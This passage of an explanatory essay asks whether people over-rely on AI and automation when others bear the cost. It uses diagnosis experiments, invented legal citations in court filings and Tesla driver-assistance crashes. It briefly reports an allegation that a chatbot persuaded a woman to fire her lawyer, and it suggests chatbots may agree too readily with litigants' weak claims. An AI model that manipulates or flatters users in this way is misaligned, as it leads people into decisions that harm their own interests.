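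More recently, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task in which they had to tell friends from enemies. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among accountable students, so accountability seems to have protected them against the less reliable aid.

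In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) asked whether doctors with full responsibility for a diagnosis use AI more carefully. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians in China, who each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers. The researchers gave each group a different account of how doctors and AI developers shared responsibility.

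| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Control group, no special allocation | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility on the physician | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompts when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Giving physicians full responsibility made no difference compared with the control group, a null result for the restraint prediction. But physicians may already assume that they are fully responsible for their diagnoses. If so, both groups felt they bore the same share of the cost, and the comparison between full and equally shared responsibility is more informative. Physicians who shared responsibility were 10 percentage points less accurate than those with full responsibility (p = 0.047), and their confidence matched their accuracy much less well. That fits the idea that people take less care when they bear less of the cost, but the evidence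 is thin, with 24 physicians per group, and nobody faced real liability.

Reminding physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI improved accuracy the most. These physicians were more likely to agree with the AI and revise their diagnoses than those in the control and full-responsibility groups, so this gain did not come from resisting the AI. Physicians assigned equal responsibility also revised more, but their diagnoses were less accurate. The timing of the reminder may have mattered more than the amount of responsibility, because it drew physicians' attention to cases where either they or the AI had to be wrong.

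### From a few cents to a large loss

Participants in these experiments could lose only small sums. A reasonable person might skip a one-minute check when an error costs 20 cents, but check very carefully with $1,000 at stake. Where people accept wrong answers to save effort, experiments with small payments therefore probably understate how careful they would be with large losses of their own. Holstein and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour substantially for 3p or 6p per image, which suggests that this kind of over-delegation responds easily to incentives.

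Larger stakes might also help people who misjudge the AI, but less reliably. A participant who is 73.5% confident in an answer about a film may bet 10 cents on it but refuse to bet $1,000, because they fear a roughly one-in-four chance of losing that much. A participant who is 99% confident might take both bets.

Also, some delegators can't tell when the AI is wrong, however hard they try. Anyone who distrusts the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball problem can check it by adding up the two prices, but a participant who has forgotten a film has nothing to check the AI's answer against. Shaw and Nave found that people with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, probably because they could find the mistake once they looked for it.

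Expertise reduces reliance on wrong AI suggestions but doesn't always prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists had the skill to rate most of these images correctly, so stronger incentives might have led them to use it. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them good reason to trust the rest.

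People who can't judge the AI's answer can still protect themselves by declining to use it or by paying an expert to check it. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could decline but rarely did when they had AI advice, even with their own money at stake. None of these experiments let people pay for an expert's opinion, as many would before a decision that could cost them their savings.

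## Court filings: lawyers and people who represent themselves

Chatbots that draft legal arguments sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Both lawyers and people who represent themselves file such drafts without looking up the cases, usually with far more at stake than the few cents in most experiments. Both groups could catch the error in the same way, but a lawyer's mistake can damage the client's case, while self-represented litigants put their own at risk. Either way, the opponent and the court waste time on the false citation.

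If people are more careless when delegating at someone else's risk, then lawyers, who risk their clients' cases, should file more unchecked citations than people who represent themselves, other things being equal. But the two groups also differ greatly in other ways, since lawyers have legal training, paid research tools and a licence they could lose. Even so, the courts' written decisions are an unusually large public record of people leaving an AI's work unchecked.

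### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025, when he realised how little data there was. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives the total a few weeks earlier as 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 cases, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. That mistake is harder to catch than an invented case, because somebody has to read the decision to notice it.

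Charlotin explains on the database's page that he includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on made-up material. He also includes a few decisions in which the AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. An entry doesn't always mean a penalty, since many courts only issue a warning. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that judges disregarded without comment. It covers the United States best, because court information is more accessible there. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

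These gaps could distort the comparison between the two groups. A judge may ignore a layperson's bad citation but feel obliged to write about a lawyer's, which would inflate the lawyers' share. But judges and opponents may also check a layperson's papers more closely because they expect mistakes, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### The larger group

Three counts of the US entries, made at different times, give a similar split. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, analysed the database as it stood in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. The other counts come from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

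| Count | Date | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn | October 2025 | 160 (58%) | 114 (42%) |
| UNC Law Library | June 2026 | About 60% of 1,058 | About 40% of 1,058 |
| Vaquill | October 2026 | 885 (59% of 1,492) | 587 (39% of 1,492) |

Taken alone, these counts contradict the cost explanation. Most of the people US courts caught with invented citations had put their own case at risk, and some had a lot to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that OpenAI's chatbot convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement with her employer. If the allegation is true, she let an AI make a decision about her own income that most people would want a professional to make.

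### How many people file without a lawyer

The split is hard to interpret without knowing what share of litigants represent themselves. The best US figures come from Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* ("pro se" means representing oneself), which covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. Their share had been almost flat for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year. It averaged nearly 20% in the last four quarters. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the increase, but the increase persisted after controlling for the pandemic, the type of case and the district. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, a second study of federal courts, by Shah and Levy,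 found that self-represented parties also file more documents per case than before.

Suppose, then, that self-represented litigants bring 20% of cases and account for 60% of the database entries, while lawyers bring the other 80% and account for 40%. Self-represented litigants would appear six times as often per case. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts their share of new federal suits and appeals higher, at about one third, which would reduce the ratio to three. Either way, adjusting for each group's share of cases widens the gap between them. The calculation is rough because the database also covers defendants and state courts, and state courts handle most cases involving people without lawyers.

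A better denominator would be the number of AI-drafted filings, but it is very hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers also showed that a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their estimate on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was close to certain.

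According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), AI drafting is especially common among people who represent themselves, which would explain part of the gap. If they used AI three times as often as lawyers, for example, a sixfold gap per case would shrink to a twofold gap per AI-drafted case. But most legal professionals also use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to a 2026 industry report cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

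More use of AI, or more attention from judges, must account for most of the growth in invented citations, because the growth in self-representation can't explain it. Federal suits by self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 55% after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while suits by represented plaintiffs fell slightly. Over a shorter period, database entries for US lawyers alone rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025.

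The counts also don't refute the restraint prediction, which is about how people usually behave when they have a lot to lose. Self-represented plaintiffs now bring more than 25,000 federal civil suits a year, while the database contains 885 entries for self-represented litigants in all US courts since 2023. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Most people may be checking their citations, or many may be skipping the check and getting lucky, since an unchecked citation that turns out to be correct leaves no trace in the record.

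### Why people without lawyers file invented cases

Someone who only wants to know whether a case exists can usually find out for free, which weakens the obvious explanation that people lack access to legal databases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query and that the free ones have gaps. But when they searched CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, for 27,949 citations from real appellate briefs, they found about 90% of them. A case missing from CourtListener may still be genuine, but its absence is a reason to look further.

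Canada provides a partial test of whether free access to case law stops people from citing non-existent cases, because its free public database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of recent decisions. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Macintosh Zheng (2026) still counted at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, so free access may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

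US judges have observed that many people also don't know AI can invent court cases. These people misjudge how reliable AI is, and a quick spot check may not correct them. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early versions were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At GPT-5.1's rate, if errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one false one. Yet someone who checked two of the ten would find both genuine 87% of the time and might reasonably trust the rest.

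Light penalties could matter too. Self-represented litigants aren't bound by lawyers' professional rules, and judges are advised to keep the courts accessible to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers’ AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that judges in New York's state courts have avoided large fines for non-lawyers. In a run of 43 US entries on Charlotin's page from January 2026, a warning was the only recorded outcome for 16 of the 25 self-represented litigants, but for just 4 of the 18 lawyers.

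Self-represented litigants may therefore have less to lose than it first appears. Someone whose claim was never likely to succeed loses little if a false citation sinks it, while the opponent still has to pay a lawyer to respond. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that many of the self-represented people whom courts have fined are also vexatious litigants, who repeatedly bring baseless cases. Lawyers for employers say that self-represented workers use AI to file large volumes of papers, which prolongs cases and raises the value of settlements. These lawyers have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, some litigants profit from filings that their opponents must pay to answer. Those litigants would fit the third-party prediction, even though they belong to the group that seemed to contradict it.

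### When relying on AI makes sense

Without AI, many self-represented litigants would have to write their own draft or not sue at all. In the model of AI advice described earlier, a person should accept any AI that is more accurate than they are. An AI doesn't have to be very accurate to do better than someone who has never written a legal complaint, so using AI to write one isn't over-delegation in itself. Filing the citations without checking them is a separate decision that is much harder to defend.

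Suppose a tenant has a $10,000 claim, with a 5% chance of winning using a self-written complaint and an 8% chance using an AI draft. On these invented figures, the draft is worth $300. It contains ten citations, which take an hour to check. If the tenant doesn't check them and any are false, the opponent's lawyer spends two hours, at $300 an hour, searching for cases that don't exist and explaining the problem to the court. At GPT-5.1's error rate, skipping the check costs the opponent nearly $300 on average. Unless the tenant's hour is worth more than that, leaving the citations unchecked is over-delegation, even before counting the court's time and the damage to the tenant's own case.

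Real litigants may gain less from AI than this tenant. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, focusing on those who wrote freely instead of filling in a court form. The AI-flagged complaints contained more citations (a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others), so there was more to check. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints were also no more likely to win.

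The higher dismissal rate may reflect weak cases that people would have dropped without AI, perhaps because a chatbot agreed with them too readily, so it doesn't show that AI makes complaints worse. Plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints were more often first-time filers (79.4% against 70.2%), so many probably had little experience with which to judge their claim or the AI's work.

Poverty seems to explain less of the AI use than one might expect. Plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to have a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. However, many people who can pay a filing fee can't afford a lawyer.

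### Lawyers in small firms

None of these excuses works well for lawyers, who know how to look up a case and have a professional duty to do so. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers in the 114 cases had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 lawyer entries, roughly 30 to 40 of which involved a product sold to lawyers. Demir cites a test in which such products gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations. Other lawyers told courts that they had been short of time, as the model predicts when checking is laborious.

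Pfefferkorn also found that, of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Solo lawyers pay their own fines and have only their own reputation to rely on, so they bear more of the loss from an error than a junior lawyer at a firm of a thousand. If the cost explanation is right, they should check more carefully. Evidence that small firms really are more careless would count against it, unless the lack of assistants and librarians makes checking harder for them.

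But this figure also needs a base rate, which is the proportion of court documents that solo and small practices file. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by these practices, so their high share of the cases is unsurprising. If they file 90% of documents, their error rate is the same as that of large firms, but if they file 70%, it is nearly four times as high. Pfefferkorn also found that lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%. This comparison has the same problem, because the two sides may file different numbers of documents or use AI to different degrees.

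### Who pays for an invented citation

| Party | When a lawyer files it | When a self-represented litigant files it |
|---|---|---|
| The filer | Fines, the opponent's fees, professional discipline, lost clients | Often only a warning, but sometimes fees, a lost claim or a ban on further filings |
| The client | A rejected brief, a lost claim, the cost of a new lawyer | There is no separate client |
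| The opponent | Fees for tracing the cases, unless the court makes the filer pay | The same, but the filer may be unable to pay |
| The court | Time spent on checks, hearings and orders | The same |

Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a recent insurance dispute in Massachusetts in which a federal judge found that a California lawyer had relied on inaccurate and fictitious cases in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. The other side must pay anything above that, and nobody reimburses the court. The plaintiffs need a new lawyer, who has to learn the case from the beginning, and they may have to sue the old one if they want compensation.

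If the opponents had spent $15,000 dealing with the false citations and changing lawyers had cost the plaintiffs $8,000 (both figures are invented), the lawyer's $10,000 would cover 43% of the $23,000 total. The lawyer's real cost share would be higher because it also includes lost fees and a damaged reputation.

The amounts vary widely. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay the opponent more than $55,000 for the time spent dealing with fabrications and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. If that sum reflects the opponent's actual costs, a typical $3,000 penalty may leave other people to bear much of the harm.

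Courts often penalize lawyers partly for what they did after someone noticed the mistake. The Oregon court found that the lawyers had deleted the false cases but left in the legal claims based on them, and called this a cover-up. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A lawyer who plans to admit any mistake immediately can therefore expect a smaller penalty than the ones that make headlines.

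Clients can lose the most while having the least control. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York federal court that entered a default judgment as punishment, so one side lost without a ruling on the merits. In January 2026, a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim in which a lawyer had cited an invented case. These clients are third parties in the strict sense, because they chose the lawyer but probably not the AI.

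Courts occasionally penalize self-represented litigants heavily too. Charlotin records that a Florida appeals court dismissed one man's appeals because of invented cases and barred him from filing again in related matters without a lawyer's signature. Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States who had been fined or ordered to pay costs, and the largest bill was more than $66,000.

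### Whether sanctions work

Invented citations became more common over three years as penalties grew. The two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case, received a $5,000 penalty in 2023. Vaquill counted 4 entries for US lawyers from that year, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Liu and colleagues note that judges have imposed harsher sanctions because milder ones had not stopped the conduct.

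However, the number of cases worldwide has fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and, by 23 November, 117 from the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months. He attributes most of it to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues had argued that better models would not solve the problem, but the newest version of ChatGPT in their comparison was about a year old by then.

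The earlier growth doesn't show that sanctions failed, because far more people were using AI. If the number of AI-drafted filings grew tenfold while cases of invented citations grew fivefold, the rate per AI-drafted filing would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers also learned to look for false citations, so they probably caught a larger share. Courts can take months to rule on a filing, so some people judges sanctioned in 2025 had filed before the best-known penalties made the news. For similar reasons, the recent fall doesn't show that sanctions worked.

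To test whether higher penalties reduce invented citations, researchers could compare courts that raised their penalties with similar courts that did not, checking the citations in a random sample of filings from each. If carelessness is the main cause, invented citations should become rarer where penalties rose. If most filers simply don't know that an AI can invent a case, larger fines would help mainly through news coverage that informs them, and a plain warning on the court's filing page might help as much.

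## Driver assistance: people inside and outside the car

Unlike a lawyer who leaves an AI's citations unchecked, a driver who stops watching the road because the car is steering itself risks their own life as well as the lives of passengers and pedestrians. If people over-delegate mainly when the harm would fall on someone else, drivers should be among the most careful delegators.

Most of the cars in question have Level 2 driver assistance, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page from the US road-safety regulator, notes that millions of vehicles already have such systems. Tesla's are called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and both are Level 2 in the cars it sells to the public. Using one of these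 systems becomes over-delegation only when the driver stops watching, because until then they are still checking everything it does.

### Seat belts and pedestrians

Long before cars could steer themselves, economists argued about whether safer cars make drivers careless with other people's lives. Econlib recounts that in the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features mandatory. Most of these protect the people in the car but not pedestrians. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. This is an early version of the third-party prediction, since a seat belt lowers the driver's share of the harm from bad driving.

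Peltzman modelled how road deaths had varied with economic and other conditions, then checked whether deaths fell below the trend once the rules took effect. He concluded that extra deaths outside the car had cancelled out the lives saved inside it. He wrote that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", a line quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

In a model of this kind, the effects of anything else that changed in the late 1960s can look like effects of the rules. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily people can misuse trends. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) also disputed the result. Later estimates of extra risk-taking were smaller. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall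 and Graham, 1984) found some, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking.

Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because US states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, collected annual figures on belt use and road deaths for every US jurisdiction up to 1997. They looked at the changes in belt use that the laws caused, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison of places with high and low belt use. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths among people outside the car should rise with belt use.

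Cohen and Einav found no significant support for this. Belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated. Riskier driving could explain the shortfall, but it should also have killed more pedestrians and cyclists. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, later added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. They found that stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

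These results count against a large Peltzman effect, but driver assistance could still produce one. Wearing a seat belt doesn't reduce the work of driving, whereas a driver with Level 2 assistance can save effort by not watching the road. In the model of AI advice described earlier, that saving is what tempts people to over-delegate. Unlike a seat belt, driver assistance may also give people the idea that the car can drive itself.

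### Who dies when driver assistance is on

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash counts as serious if somebody died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. In a comment to the regulator, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called this the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

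Tesla has filed about 85% of the reports. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 3,763 separate Tesla crashes, including 1,043 in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. Lambert's *Tesla's record month* (2026) reported a new monthly record of 236 in July 2026. Four of those crashes were fatal.

These data don't give a crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on, and Tesla publishes no audited figure. There were 73% more crashes in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but if drivers had used the systems for twice as many miles, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 13%. Comparisons between manufacturers are also unreliable, since companies whose cars automatically report crashes learn about more of them than companies that rely on customers to call.

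The public files also rarely show who was hurt. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), which used 2,703 of the reports, lists a field for the worst injury in each crash, but that field doesn't identify the injured person. A written account of the crash usually would, but Tesla has withheld it as confidential in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

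Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, has therefore been matching Tesla's reports to local news stories by place, time and type of vehicle. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* listed nine matches by mid-October 2026. Lambert's article on the July record describes another, in Maryland, that is not on the list. Together the ten crashes killed at least twelve people:

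| Who died | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and passengers of the Teslas | 7 | Three cars left the road, two stopped in freeway lanes and two turned left into the path of another vehicle |
| People on motorcycles | 3 | One collision at an intersection, and one with a Tesla that was turning left |
| People in other cars | 2 | One Tesla ran a stop sign and another crossed a median |
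| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0 | |

More than half of the dead were inside the Tesla. The sample isn't random, though, because Electrek was looking for crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. It therefore leaves out cases already linked to Autopilot or FSD, including some pedestrian deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

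Gaps in the underlying reports could also distort the split. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that alerts Tesla, which probably hides more deaths inside the car than outside it. But hitting a pedestrian may not set off an airbag, so a manufacturer might not hear about some of those crashes.

A crash report also doesn't prove that the system was driving at the moment of impact. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. It was one of nearly 50 Tesla crashes that NHTSA has singled out for special investigation since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot,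 so the driver's mistake wasn't over-delegation.

### The comparison with ordinary driving

To learn whether driver assistance shifts harm to outsiders, we would need to know who dies when people drive similar cars themselves. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an estimated 36,640 US road deaths in 2025 and more than 7,000 pedestrian deaths a year, or roughly 19% of the total. If pedestrians died in 19% of fatal crashes with driver assistance too, a random set of ten would include no pedestrian deaths about 12% of the time. The absence of pedestrian deaths from the table is therefore weak evidence that the systems are less dangerous to pedestrians, especially if people mostly use them where few people walk.

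National totals can't show how many victims were inside or outside the car, because that depends on which car is being studied. When two cars collide and one person dies, the death is inside one car and outside the other. A fair comparison would use the same models, driven by hand on the same kinds of road by similar people. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* shows how researchers can adjust one manufacturer's overall crash rates for road type and driver age. To do the same for victims, researchers would need to know who the victims were.

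One study appears to show a shift in harm towards people outside the car. *Synthesizing fatal crashes involving partially automated vehicles* (Gajera, Pulugurtha and colleagues, 2023) compared fatal crashes of partially automated cars with those of ordinary cars nearby. The partially automated cars were more likely to be in fatal crashes with people outside motor vehicles, such as pedestrians.

However, a larger pedestrian share of fatal crashes doesn't have to mean more pedestrian deaths. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 fatal crashes, 20 of which kill a pedestrian. If automation prevented 40 of the other 80 crashes and none of the 20, the pedestrian share would rise from 20% to 33% with no additional pedestrian deaths. Something like this is plausible, because Gajera and colleagues also found that lane-keeping assistance reduces the number of cars that run off the road. They found that automatic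 braking for pedestrians reduces collisions with pedestrians too, so the systems may help people both inside and outside the car, but to different degrees.

Motorcyclists may be a special case. When Fortune (2022) covered an early release of the federal data, safety advocates were already pointing to a rise in motorcyclist deaths in crashes with Teslas using driver assistance. Three of the twelve people in the table were on motorcycles. Electrek notes that for one of these crashes, in Moraine, Ohio, the car's video and the withheld account would show whether the system had detected the motorcycle at all. If it hadn't, the pattern of victims would reflect what the cameras miss more than whom drivers care about.

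### Two inattentive drivers

On 23 March 2018, a car in partial automation mode veered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, into the area between a freeway and a diverging ramp. It hit a crash barrier at highway speed and caught fire, and the driver died. An earlier crash had damaged the barrier, so it gave less protection than it should have. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, a page from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists issues in the case including driver distraction, overreliance on automation, the limits of the system and the way it monitored the driver.

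The best-known case with victims outside the car is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. CBT News reports that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

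According to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility in August 2025. That left about two thirds with McGee. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Electrek (2026) calls the verdict the first major win for plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case over Autopilot.

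Later that month, Tesla asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending after the coalition's filing.

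The victim of a single crash is very weak evidence of what the driver stood to lose, which depends on all the crashes that could follow from looking away. Sorting by victim makes the first crash look like evidence against the cost explanation and the second like evidence for it, even though the two drivers took much the same risk. Anyone who goes through an intersection at 62 mph without looking could hit a truck and die. McGee survived because of what happened to be in front of the car, which he could not have known when he reached for the phone.

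The same is true of the crash in which a Tesla crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026. The other car's driver died, and the Tesla's driver went to hospital with moderate injuries, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

The verdict can't explain McGee's behaviour either, because in 2019 drivers had little reason to expect a jury to make Tesla pay for part of the harm they caused. Drivers today have more reason, since Tesla has also settled several cases, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). This could create some moral hazard, but only over money, because drivers still bear the risk of being killed themselves.

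### Ignoring the risk or misjudging it

About a third of the people in the table seem to have been driving the Tesla. This is a rough figure from a poor sample, but we can use it in the earlier numerical example. A delegator who bears a third of the penalty requires an AI that is right about 92% of the time, even if they don't care about anyone else, compared with 94% for one who bears all of it. So if drivers judged the risks correctly, the harm that falls on other people should make them only slightly less careful.

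Many drivers also have people they love in the car. Genesis Mendoza Martinez was driving with his brother Caleb on a California freeway in February 2023 when his Model S, travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across the lanes. Genesis died and Caleb was badly hurt, according to a September 2026 report on 凤凰网. In another crash on Electrek's list, a passer-by rescued a baby from a burning Tesla after her mother had died. Inattention may not have caused these crashes, but if it did, indifference to other people is an unlikely explanation.

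Misjudged reliability fits this case better. The Mendoza family's lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements had misled customers about what the system could do. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but in May 2025 the judge also found the name misleading and let the fraudulent misrepresentation claim go ahead. Tesla settled in September 2026, so no jury decided whether the driver had believed the advertising.

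Experience may not correct such a belief, because fatal errors are so rare. The death rate on American roads is 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, or one death every 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover that distance. Even with a system ten times as deadly as ordinary driving, that person would average one death every 760 years or so. Drivers do learn something from smaller errors, which are more common, but a system that rarely makes them will seem safe to almost everyone who uses it. Drivers can then feel safe enough to look at a phone for longer, even though the rare situations the system can't handle are as dangerous as ever.

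Lambert believes this is already happening. In Electrek's July article, he calls the latest version of FSD the most capable Level 2 system in a consumer car, and writes that he constantly sees drivers using their phones and tricking the system that checks whether they are watching. *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, a news report on an earlier federal investigation, reports NHTSA's finding that Tesla's systems did too little to keep drivers engaged. Neither account follows the same people over time, so neither can show that attention fades with experience. People also reach for dropped phones in cars without automation.

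To measure the change, researchers would have to film drivers from the day they get the car and record how long they look away from the road after a week, a month and a year. The same recordings could help separate misjudgment of the system from indifference to other people's risk. A driver who looks away at 70 mph on a freeway risks their own life, but in a collision at 25 mph in a town centre, the driver will probably survive and a pedestrian may not. Drivers who misjudge the system would probably look away wherever they think it works well, while those indifferent to other people's risk would probably look away more in town than their own ratings of the system justify.

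Some fatal crashes don't fit either explanation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla has withheld its accounts of what happened. The drivers may have been asleep or ill, or they may have been paying attention but had no time to react when the system stopped the cars.

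Drivers' judgment also depends on how well the car warns them of its limits. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how FSD copes with glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek, the agency found that the system fails to warn drivers when such conditions blind its cameras. A driver who expects a warning may keep trusting the car when its cameras can't see, and the car may hit a pedestrian even if the driver cares a great deal about pedestrians. Higher damages would do little to help that driver, whose own life is already at risk, but a reliable warning might.

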